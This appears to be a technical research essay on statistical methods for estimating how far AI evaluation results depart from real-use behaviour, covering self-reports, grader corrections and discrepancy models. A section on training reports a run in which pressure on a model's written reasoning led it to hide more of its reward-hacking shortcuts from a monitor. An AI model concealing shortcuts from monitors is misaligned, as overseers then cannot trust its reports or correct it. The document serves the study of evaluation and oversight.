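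*AgentHabit* (2026) describes agents' behaviour in everyday tasks on 23 dimensions, such as what an agent does when it can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. It also asks each model to pick the option that best describes what it usually does. The answer matched the model's most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But if most agents handle a situation in the same way, a model could beat random guessing by describing a typical agent, with no knowledge of itself.

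*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models asked about themselves mostly describe a typical agent. A model's answers about itself correlated at 0.24 with its measured behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.35 with that behaviour. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. On average, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

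Generic answers are useful where models behave alike. In the study's capability tests, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. In its tests of how agents apply policies, about 97% was model-specific. An evaluator choosing between two agents needs to know about this model-specific variation, but the self-reports contained almost no information about it.

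Naming the model did lower the answers for behaviours where a high rate is harmful, with self-reports 0.15 below the same model's reports about a generic agent. Asking both questions would show how much more favourably a model describes itself than other agents, but not whether its description of those agents is accurate.

### What is left for the discrepancy model

If a self-rating carries almost no information about behaviour, a discrepancy model should learn to ignore it. In the model proposed for AI evaluations, the slope β₁ would shrink towards zero and the intensity term g would flatten, which leaves

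logit(rate) = β₀ + u(s) + release effect + nugget

The intercept is then the average behaviour in the audited cases, and the structure term u extends the auditors' findings to similar tasks. This is like interpolating between weather stations without a weather simulator. It can still work well if the audits cover the important kinds of task. But its accuracy comes almost entirely from behavioural data, and for a task unlike any in the audits it predicts little more than the overall average.

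A correlation near zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. The term g could still fit a curved one, for instance if models that rate themselves as very cautious or very bold break rules more often than those in between. With 25 models, though, a flexible curve would fit noise even more easily than a straight line would.

The audits therefore matter more than the questionnaire. In the invented example with an average rate of 20%, an evaluator learns more about a model from a single observed case than from a self-rating with a correlation of 0.09, however many times the evaluator repeats the question. Repetition reduces the noise in the answers, which was already negligible in Contreras's study.

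### Asking about one specific behaviour

The best results for self-reports come from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while stated intentions to perform specific acts reach about 0.47. For a model, a trait question might be whether it is cautious, and an intention question might be whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game.

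Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models and compared the answers with behaviour on four tasks. They measured risk-taking with the card game, sycophancy with a conformity test, implicit bias with a word-association test, and honesty by testing whether the model's stated confidence was well calibrated. In some runs, the model did the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation. In others, it did them in separate conversations, so it could not see its earlier answers during the task.

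| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Spread removed, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 15% |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.2% |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 25% |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.25 over all four tasks and 0.40 with the implicit bias task left out, close to the human figure. The trait questionnaire did not predict behaviour. Only three of its 88 correlations were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the four or five expected by chance.

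Contreras tested whether models that rate themselves as more guarded are more guarded than other models. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a single model's answers and behaviour moved together when they varied the random seed, the system prompt and the temperature (how random the model's word choices are). Their correlation of 0.67 for honesty could therefore help an evaluator predict how a change of settings would affect a model whose behaviour they had already measured, but it doesn't help to identify the most honest model.

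Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the collapse for sycophancy occurred because the questionnaire influenced the behaviour that came after it, since a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Models answered the questionnaire fairly consistently whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (the correlation was 0.59), but their behaviour in the two arrangements was unrelated (−0.02), and for Qwen 235B it almost reversed (−0.96). The questionnaire would normally be absent in deployment, so the figures for separate conversations are the relevant ones.

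For implicit bias, behaviour was nearly identical in both arrangements (0.98), and the negative correlation remained. A model produced more stereotypes in the settings where it stated a stronger intention to avoid them. A statistical correction can use a negative relationship as well as a positive one, and using this one removes a quarter of the spread. But the analyst would need paired data to discover the sign, and anyone who took the answers at face value would adjust the prediction in the wrong direction.

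The correlations also vary widely around these averages. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and LLaMA 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even within one conversation, so applying a slope estimated from the other models to its self-reports would have made predictions worse than ignoring those reports. Each model would need its own slope, but an evaluator with enough behavioural data to estimate that slope would gain little from the self-report.

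Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 detailed personas to play. The personas generally made questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but no model's answers became reliably linked to its behaviour, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Some of these failures may come from the behavioural tests. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large study of people by Frey and colleagues in which different questionnaires about risk agreed with one another. Behavioural tests of risk-taking correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. If two behavioural tests disagree, no self-report can predict both well. An evaluator would do better to ask about and measure the particular risk that matters in use.

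### Training that changes the report

A model's written reasoning is also a self-report, since it describes the model's own work. A monitor can search it for signs of shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task. If the model mentions most of its shortcuts, the number of mentions is a useful simulator of the number taken, and an analyst can correct for the shortcuts it doesn't mention.

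Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that disrupted this relationship. The run was not part of any released model. Its training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

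Suppose an analyst had estimated shortcuts from the frequency of the terms throughout training, using the relationship between the two at the start. The terms fell to 0.39 of their original frequency, so the analyst would have inferred that shortcuts fell by 61%. Judging by the solutions, shortcuts rose to 1.26 times their original level, so the estimate would have been too low by a factor of 1.26 / 0.39, or 3.2 (a log ratio of 1.17).

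Counting shortcuts that the model mentions would have been safer than counting words, but still misleading:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned, out of 100 taken | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Correct multiplier | 1.13 | 1.57 |
| Estimate using the multiplier from the start | 100 | 72 |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from one run of each kind. The factor of 3.2 is approximate because the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are an indirect measure.

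Training can also make reports more candid. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes self-report fine-tuning, which uses short two-part conversations. The model first answers a factual question, such as what to call the death of cells through injury or disease, and the user then asks whether it was telling the truth. The model learns to say yes if it answered "necrosis", which is correct, and to admit that it was not if it answered "apoptosis", which is wrong. Including both cases matters because a model trained only on wrong answers could learn to confess every time, which would make its confessions uninformative. The larger aim is to get models to report hidden objectives as well as wrong facts.

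An old correction would also be wrong for a model that had become more candid, but in the other direction. Suppose a model admits a fifth of its violations before training that makes it more candid, and four fifths afterwards. The correct multiplier falls from 5 to 1.25. An analyst who still multiplied by 5 would estimate four times the true number of violations, which would make the model look worse after it became more honest.

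In both cases, training changed or could change the discrepancy while the questions and tasks stayed the same. More audits of the earlier model would only make the outdated correction more precise. The analyst needs new paired data after any training that rewards or penalises a model's self-reports. The analyst also has to judge the behaviour in those data from evidence other than the self-report, such as the finished work or a log of the model's actions.

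## Corrections that use no Gaussian process

The two-part model, with its structure and intensity terms, can estimate a rate for a kind of task that nobody has audited, but it relies on a kernel that a dozen audits can barely check. An evaluator who only wants the average rate over all uses doesn't need a kernel. Auditing a random sample of those uses is enough, and easily collected scores for many more uses can make the estimate more precise.

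### Correcting an average with a random sample

Suppose a language model grades N cases from real use, and people carefully label another n cases drawn at random from the same uses. Let f be the grader's verdict and y the correct one, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Over any set of cases,

average of y = average of f + average of (y − f)

The last term is the average discrepancy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate the first term on the right from the N graded cases and the second from the n labelled ones:

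estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

variance = Var(y − f) / n + Var(f) / N

The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the grader is, because any bias in f cancels. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

For example, suppose a system breaks a rule in 4% of uses, and the earlier grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent cases. The grader flags 5.5% of 50,000 cases. In 1,000 labelled cases, suppose it correctly flags 36 violations, misses 4 and wrongly flags 19 innocent cases. The average of y − f is (4 − 19) / 1,000, or −1.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.5% − 1.5% = 4.0%. The estimate's variance is 0.0228 / 1,000 + 0.0520 / 50,000, so the 95% interval extends about one percentage point either side.

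A worse grader can do harm. If it wrongly flags 48 innocent cases instead of 19, the interval becomes wider than the one from the labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, fixes this with a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. For an average, it amounts to

estimate = labelled average of y − λ × (labelled average of f − overall average of f)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is Cov(y, f) / Var(f). With this λ, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) Var(y) / n, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones.

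| Estimate of the 4% rate | Grader with 19 false alarms | Grader with 48 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 5.5% ± 0.2 | 8.4% ± 0.2 |
| Labels alone | 4.0% ± 1.2 | 4.0% ± 1.2 |
| Plain correction | 4.0% ± 1.0 | 4.0% ± 1.4 |
| Correction with the best λ | 4.0% ± 0.8 | 4.0% ± 1.0 |

Using the grader alone gives by far the narrowest intervals, but both miss the true rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also found that treating predictions as measurements produced intervals that excluded the true value in all seven of their applications. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the correction and 449 without it.

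In practice the analyst has to estimate λ from the labels, which is hard when there are few of them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) pulls the estimate towards a more stable value. As rules of thumb, the paper suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2, and that nobody should report statistics from fewer than 15 labels. The two graders in the table have ρ² values of 0.57 and 0.36. Fifteen labels are far too few for rare behaviours, since at a rate of 4% they would usually contain one violation or none.

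Arawjo also found that a judge's raw scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect", perhaps because a small consistent bias stands out more when there is little noise. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, make a similar argument about language models that imitate participants in experiments. They cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

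### Outside the sampled uses

These corrections depend on drawing the labelled cases at random from the uses of interest. If auditors label only ordinary chats, the corrected estimate applies only to ordinary chats, no matter how many coding sessions the grader has scored.

The reweighting that corrects an evaluation's mix of tasks can also help if the labels cover every kind of use but in the wrong proportions. If coding makes up 5% of the labelled cases but 50% of real use, each labelled coding case counts ten times as much as it would in a representative sample. Reweighting can't correct for coding if no coding cases are labelled, whereas a Gaussian process would still give an answer, based on the kernel.

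Labels from one period can sometimes be used to correct estimates for a later one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues estimated the number of plankton in images from 2014 using labels from 2013, although the proportion of plankton had changed. They assumed that the classifier's error rates for plankton and for debris had stayed the same. With two classes, this assumption gives the same formula that corrects a biased grader's flagged rate. An evaluator could use it to apply a grader's known error rates to a new release, but the correction would fail if the new release's violations were harder to spot.

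### Estimates for each kind of question

A single average hides differences between tasks. If the 1,000 labels cover 20 equally common categories, each category has 50 labels, which would contain about two violations at a 4% rate. Estimates for each category then have to rely more on the cheap scores.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* describes a method for this, called LACE. For a question characteristic z, such as difficulty, it estimates a model's accuracy as

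labelled accuracy near z − β(z) × (labelled average signal near z − overall average signal near z)

Suppose a model answers 70% of the labelled hard questions correctly. A judge scores the model's answers to those questions 0.65 on average, and its answers to all the hard questions 0.60. The labelled questions were probably a little easier than the average hard question, so with β = 0.8 the estimate falls to 70% − 0.8 × 5 points = 66%. If the labelled questions are chosen at random, the difference between the two average scores is zero on average, so a poor choice of β reduces precision but doesn't introduce bias. For separate groups of questions, the estimate is exactly unbiased with any fixed β. On a continuous scale, LACE uses a kernel to decide which questions count as near z, which introduces some bias if accuracy changes quickly with z.

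The researchers tested LACE on eight benchmarks and three models, with 500 questions per benchmark and labels for 50, 100 or 200 of them. LACE combined six signals, including judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. Its mean squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than with labels alone, and it was the best method in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels.

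These conditions were favourable. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was much stronger than the models it judged and could probably answer many of the questions itself. Human and AI judges often disagree more about behaviour than about whether an answer is correct, which would reduce the gain. The errors also apply only to the same 500 questions, so they leave out uncertainty about how a model would do on other questions.

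### Bounding the error on a new question

Another approach estimates how wrong the simulator is likely to be instead of trying to correct it. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) applies this approach to language models that imitate people answering surveys. For each question, the data included real answers from a sample of people and simulated answers from a model.

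The difficulty is that a sample of people doesn't reveal exactly what the whole population would say. For each question, Lin and colleagues therefore construct a confidence set for the true human answer and take the largest discrepancy from the simulated answer within that set. They then sort these worst-case discrepancies. To bound the error on a share τ of new questions, they read off the value at position

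γτ + (1 − γ)

in the sorted list, where γ is the average confidence level of the sets. With γ = 0.87 and τ = 0.9, the position is 0.913, or about the 215th of 235 questions. The shift up the list is needed because some confidence sets miss the true answer, and the discrepancy for those questions may be too small.

The result requires no assumptions about how the simulator works, but it requires many questions drawn independently from the same population as the new one. With 235 questions, the finite-sample guarantee loses about ten percentage points, so a 90% bound is guaranteed to cover only about 80% of new questions. The guarantee also requires a further shift up the list. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, and with a dozen audited categories it would be roughly 50 points. That would make the guarantee almost useless for the AI audits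 that seem feasible now.

Lin and colleagues used 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with about 500 human answers and 200 simulated answers to each. GPT-4o was the most reliable of the four models. All four did better than uniformly random answers on more than 80% of the questions but had large errors on the hardest ones.

A simple comparison method ignored the language models' answers and predicted the human response to each held-out question from human responses to the nearest questions in embedding space. It did surprisingly well over most of the curve. This is evidence for a smooth kernel, because it shows that distance between embeddings can carry information about how people respond. However, surveys often ask several nearly identical questions in a row, which makes such prediction easier. The result also concerns the answers themselves, as ProEval's kernels do, and not the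 simulator's errors.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use similar data to choose a sample size. An interval based on simulated answers narrows as their number grows, but the simulator's bias stays the same, so the interval eventually excludes the human average. In their illustration, the human average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6, and the interval excludes 0.4 once there are about 18 simulated answers. They choose the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still cover the human average for nearly all questions in a set of similar ones.

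An evaluator could treat test runs the same way. If 1,000 runs turned out to be only as informative as 20 real cases, a score of 10% would be compatible with a real rate of up to about 23%, even before the method widens the interval further.

### Pooling groups and graders

Hierarchical models also don't require specifying distances between tasks. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) group questions into subdomains and domains. Each group has its own effect, drawn from a common distribution, which produces the same kind of shrinkage as in the correction of OpenAI's forecasts. They recommend these models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests such as the t-test are unreliable.

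Strictly speaking, a hierarchical model with normal effects is a Gaussian process with a simple kernel that gives every pair of different groups the same correlation. For a group with no data, the model predicts the overall average, with an error bar that reflects how much groups differ.

Two comparisons suggest that pooling is useful. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. In an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. NIST's *New Report* describes an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks. A hierarchical model gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but it required more assumptions.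 Neither comparison includes behaviour in real use, so both concern how precise evaluation scores are, not how far they depart from that behaviour.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, extend the approach to graders. Their simplest model has an underlying score

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

where the grader variable is +1 for an AI grader and −1 for a human. The AI grader's bias is then 2β₁. A set of estimated cutpoints converts φ into a mark from 1 to 10. The analyst can add an effect for each system under test, an interaction between grader and system to detect favouritism, and a term for length. All of their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are.

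The same equation could describe the discrepancy between evaluation and real use. If the variable is +1 for real use and −1 for the evaluation, 2β₁ is the average discrepancy on the logit scale. Interactions with task category would then replace the structure term, and they would require no assumption about which categories are similar.

### Treating every prompt separately

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, share no information between prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of producing the behaviour, with its own Beta(a, b) prior. If the behaviour appears in r of n runs, the posterior is

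Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

GPT-4o mini refused 98 of 100 harmful requests when it always picked the most probable next word. With ordinary random sampling and 50 runs per request, only about 94 were estimated to have a refusal probability above 95%, and at least one was almost never refused.

The algorithm can also use the posterior to choose which prompt to run next, picking the one that should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen threshold. In a comparison of two models on 80 prompts, this reduced the uncertainty faster than running every prompt equally often. On the harmful requests it made no clear difference, because most prompts gave similar results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) takes a related approach, adding runs until the intervals reach a chosen width.

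When prompts are modelled independently, results on tested prompts don't help predict the response to a new one. Longjohn and colleagues used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for refusals. An analyst who had seen a model refuse almost all of 100 harmful requests would still predict a 50% chance of refusal for the next one, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 99.8%. The method was designed to describe a fixed set of prompts, and for that purpose independence avoids the risk of a bad kernel. The method doesn't estimate the discrepancy between tests and use.

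### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Paired data needed | Guarantee | Estimate for an unaudited kind of task | New release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered estimate | Random labelled sample of the target uses | Valid average in large samples, however poor the cheap score | None | Needs new labels |
| LACE | Random labels near each value of interest | No bias for separate groups, some for continuous scales | Only between nearby values on the chosen scale | Needs new labels |
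| Quantile curve | Many tasks with real and simulated results | Bounds the error for a stated share of new tasks | The same bound for every task | Needs new calibration |
| Hierarchical and grader models | Labels from several groups | Depends on the model being right | Overall average | Average of past releases, if they are exchangeable |
| Independent priors | None, only repeated test runs | Depends on the priors, and covers the tested prompts only | Returns the prior | Starts again |
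| Two-part Gaussian process | Audits of varied tasks, ideally from several releases | Depends on the kernel and the mean being right | Weighted by similarity to audited tasks | Reuses the old discrepancy |

Assuming smoothness helps most when labels are scarce. Suppose auditors have examined ten categories. Two that resemble a new category have discrepancies of 1 on the logit scale, and the other eight have none. A hierarchical model predicts about 0.2 for the new category. A Gaussian process with variance 1 might give the new category a correlation of 0.8 with each of the two similar categories and no correlation with the rest. If the two similar categories have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the Gaussian process predicts 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.7) = 0.94, ignoring noise, with a standard deviation of 0.50. For an evaluation score of 2%, the corrected rate is 2.4% under the hierarchical model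 and 5.0% under the Gaussian process.

If the kernel is right, the second answer is much better. But if similar tasks don't have similar errors, and the new discrepancy is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1, the typical error of the second answer is about 1.4. That is almost three times the error given by the model, and the analyst couldn't tell this from the calculation. This mistake can't happen with a method based on random sampling, which gives no estimate for the category until someone labels cases from it.

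The LACE experiments show this trade-off. One comparison method fitted a regression to the labels and used its predictions without correction. With 50 labels, its mean squared error was 3.2 times smaller than with labels alone. Correcting for the regression's bias added so much noise that this factor fell to 1.06. With 200 labels, the factors were 2.0 without the correction and 1.5 with it, so the correction removed less of the advantage. LACE did better than either version, which suggests that better signals can partly ease the trade-off between bias and noise. OpenAI's deployment simulation likewise improves the simulator itself.

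An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of method. The prediction-powered estimate can use predictions from any source that didn't use the labelled sample, including a Gaussian process fitted to earlier audits. The corrected average would remain valid even if the kernel were wrong. The predictions would add little precision, though, because a category's violation rate is a weak predictor of whether a particular case is a violation. If half of all uses have a rate of 2% and the other half a rate of 10%, knowing the category explains only about 3% of the variation between cases.

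The random sample is therefore more useful as a check. Suppose the Gaussian process implies an average rate of 5% over all uses, and 1,000 randomly chosen cases contain 90 violations. The sample's 95% interval is roughly 7% to 11%. Unless the Gaussian process's error bars are wide, its kernel, its mean or its older audits must be misleading. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the Gaussian process is right, since errors in different categories can cancel in the average.

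## When stationarity and exchangeability fail

Nobody can audit every kind of task, or a model's real use before its release. A discrepancy model estimates the missing errors from errors measured elsewhere. Stationarity justifies this between kinds of task, and exchangeability justifies it between separate units such as releases. An analyst can hardly check either assumption when paired data are sparse.

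### What the assumptions allow

With a stationary kernel, the covariance between two discrepancies is

Cov(δ(x), δ(x′)) = σ² r(x − x′)

Setting x′ = x gives a variance of σ² everywhere. An analyst can therefore estimate σ² and the length scale from audited regions and apply them to unaudited ones. If the discrepancy is larger or changes faster in an unaudited region, the error bars there will be too narrow. Nearby audits will also get too much weight, which pulls the central estimate towards errors that don't apply there.

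If a sequence of exchangeable units, such as model releases, could continue indefinitely, an analyst can treat their discrepancies as independent draws from one unknown distribution, learn about that distribution from the units measured so far, and predict the next discrepancy. If the next release comes from a different distribution, measuring more old releases only makes the prediction interval more precise for the old distribution.

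### Error bars for a rare, high-stakes task

Suppose auditors have examined many ordinary office tasks, and the discrepancies have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The new task is moving large sums of money. It resembles nothing in the audits, so the model falls back on a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the system breaks a rule in 1% of test runs, the 95% interval for the rate in use is

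1% × exp(±1.96 × 0.4) = 0.46% to 2.2%

Suppose the system's behaviour changes abruptly when the sums are large, and the true standard deviation of discrepancies for such tasks is 1.5. The interval then contains the true rate only 40% of the time. A correct interval would run from 0.05% to 19%.

Including a few high-stakes tasks in the audits doesn't solve this. If they make up one audit in 20, the fitted variance is roughly the average, (19 × 0.4² + 1.5²) / 20 = 0.26, a standard deviation of 0.51. The 95% intervals would then contain the truth for 99% of ordinary tasks and 50% of high-stakes ones. Coverage over all tasks would be 96%, so checking overall coverage wouldn't reveal the problem.

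OpenAI's simulation understated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, which is a real example of an abrupt miss, though not a high-stakes one. For GPT-5.4's other 19 categories, the typical log ratio between forecast and observed rates was 0.56. If the calculator hacking forecast came from about three simulated cases, counting noise would raise the standard deviation to about 0.8. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies would then have a 95% interval of 0.35 to 8.3, but Williams and colleagues observed 35.2.

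Very rare failures may never appear in a simulation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, but they say this would not be enough if a model's new abilities create failures that old conversations don't elicit.

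### Kernels that vary from place to place

One repair is to transform the inputs. The analyst replaces x with a function w(x) chosen so that correlation depends only on distance in w:

Cov(δ(x), δ(x′)) = σ² r(w(x) − w(x′))

For payments, w might be the logarithm of the amount, so that $10 and $100 are as far apart as $10,000 and $100,000. If the system treats payments above some limit differently, w can stretch the scale around that limit, but the analyst has to know where the limit is or have audits close together on both sides of it. A transformation also leaves the variance at σ² everywhere. It can stop an office task from influencing the estimate for a large payment, but it can't make the interval for that payment wider than the one in the example.

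A deep Gaussian process treats w as unknown and gives it its own Gaussian process prior, so the data determine where to stretch the scale. This takes far more data than a fixed transformation, because the analyst is estimating two unknown functions from the same audits. If the outer process is stationary, the prior variance is again the same everywhere.

Region-specific kernels do allow the variance to change. The analyst divides the tasks into regions, such as low and high stakes, and estimates a separate variance and length scale in each. Sun and colleagues' locally fitted processes for sunlight worked this way, but they had 1,535 stations. With few audits, the variance in a region is very uncertain, even if the discrepancies are independent and normal:

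| Audits in the region | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

Three high-stakes audits could therefore show that the ordinary standard deviation is wrong, but they could not supply a reliable replacement.

### Extra inputs and intermediate variables

Sometimes a discrepancy looks abrupt because the model lacks an input. In *Learning model discrepancy*, Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021) model a five-storey test structure and give the Gaussian process the simulator's output as an input alongside x, with separate length scales. If the output is irrelevant, its fitted length scale can grow until the output has almost no effect. An evaluator could add the harm that a mistake would cause as an input, but the audits would have to cover several levels of harm, because otherwise the prior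 alone determines that length scale.

Yuchi and colleagues use quantities that the simulator calculates on the way to its answer, called intermediate variables. Their model is

observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(ν(x, θ)) + noise

where ν is the list of intermediate variables. Their simulator predicts the binding energy of an atomic nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons. They had 500 simulations of 75 nuclei and wanted predictions for 885. Many of those nuclei lie outside the range of the 75, so a discrepancy based on proton and neutron numbers would have to extrapolate. Two nuclei with very different numbers can still have similar intermediate variables, which may turn the extrapolation into interpolation.

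Yuchi and colleagues screened 26 variables with a clear physical meaning, first singly and then in pairs. They list five that helped individually, but they also describe two of those five as making the errors larger. The best pair was two forms of electrical energy, and adding a third variable did not help. When they fitted the simulator and the discrepancy together, the typical error over the 885 nuclei was 1.59 MeV, compared with 1.80 when they fitted the simulator first and 1.82 without a discrepancy term. Both fits with a discrepancy term used the intermediate variables, so the drop from 1.80 to 1.59 is evidence for fitting everything together. They did not compare either fit with one whose discrepancy was based on proton and neutron numbers, so how much the intermediate variables contributed is unknown.

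For an AI evaluation, the intermediate variables might be the number of tool calls, the length of the reasoning or whether the system checks its permissions before acting. Evaluators can record these for any task they test, even one that nobody has audited. Choosing among them is risky with little data. If 26 independent variables are all irrelevant, the chance that at least one passes a significance test at the 5% level is 74%.

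### Internal and external discrepancy

Evaluators can learn something about the discrepancy variance for a high-stakes task without any records of real use. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides the discrepancy into two parts. Internal discrepancy is the part that experiments on the simulator can reveal, such as the effect of varying a setting that the simulator normally holds fixed. External discrepancy is everything else, including processes that nobody knew to model.

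To measure the internal part, the analyst picks an input x, runs the simulator under many small changes to its assumptions, and records the average shift and the spread of the outputs. The analyst then repeats this at other inputs. If the results are similar, one average will do. Otherwise both quantities become functions of x:

corrected simulator(x) = simulator(x) + bias(x) + spread(x) × random error

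Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a predator-prey model. They varied the starting populations, let the birth, death and predation rates drift over time, and repeated the experiment at 60 settings of the model. The bias and spread both changed substantially from one setting to another, and the researchers warn that a single average would have grossly oversimplified the discrepancy.

The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to vary the wording, the tools, the system prompt and the grader. Suppose five versions of an office task give violation rates of 9%, 10%, 10%, 11% and 12%, while five versions of a payment task give 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 15%. On the logit scale, the standard deviations are 0.12 and 1.25. Evaluators would know before any audit that a variance learned on office tasks is too small for payment tasks. But the spread is only a rough guide to the total discrepancy, because real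 use may differ from all five versions in the same way.

### Tasks, models and releases

Exchangeability can fail differently for tasks, for models from different developers and for successive releases of one model.

Auditors seldom choose tasks at random. They audit tasks with accessible records and clear rules, and the remaining tasks may have larger discrepancies for the same reasons they are hard to audit. Sampling at random from a full list of tasks would solve this. Where that is impossible, the analyst can sort tasks into groups beforehand and assume exchangeability only within each group. OpenAI's data support this grouping, since the simulation tended to understate disallowed content but not the other behaviours.

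Models from different developers may share training data or even an ancestor, so ten models can provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Climate scientists have the same problem with simulators that share code. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction*, kept one representative simulation from each modelling group to make exchangeability a more reasonable assumption. Models can also react differently to the same change. When Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models on 180 transcripts, instructing the models to help users check the answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A correction for the surrounding software that was learned from the first model would therefore have been wrong for the second.

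The order of releases carries information because a developer who finds a failure in one release will usually train the next one to avoid it, perhaps using the same tests that evaluators will run. The newest release may also have tools that no earlier release had. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. Astfalck and colleagues reconstructed sea temperature and sea ice during the last ice age. The simulated ice depended too strongly on the simulated temperature for the ice maps to be exchangeable, so they assumed instead that the relationship between temperature and ice was exchangeable across simulators. An evaluator could similarly allow scores to rise or fall with each release and assume only that the relationship between the score and the discrepancy is exchangeable.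 To estimate that relationship, the evaluator would need audits at several scores within each release.

### An interval for the fourth release

If releases are exchangeable and their discrepancies are normally distributed, three measured discrepancies are enough for an interval for the next one. With mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

d̄ ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) = d̄ ± 4.97s

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new release's own variation, and the 1/3 accounts for uncertainty about the mean. The 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. It is much larger than the usual 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from only three values is imprecise.

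Applied to the log ratios for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the formula gives:

| Category | Mean | Standard deviation | Uncertainty for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.60 | 0.05 | A factor of 1.3 either way |
| Hate | 0.21 | 0.57 | A factor of 17 either way |

For harassment, the rate in use should be between 1.4 and 2.3 times the simulation's forecast. For hate, it could be anywhere from 0.07 to 21 times the forecast, a range that gives practically no information.

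We chose both categories after seeing the data. Harassment has the steadiest ratios of the nine categories in the earlier correction, and its interval is almost certainly too narrow. Counting noise alone should give its log ratios a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the observed 0.05 is partly luck. If the standard deviation were 0.14 and known exactly, the factor would be about 1.4. Hate is closer to typical, with the fourth-largest standard deviation of the nine. The same formula gives self-harm a factor of over 100.

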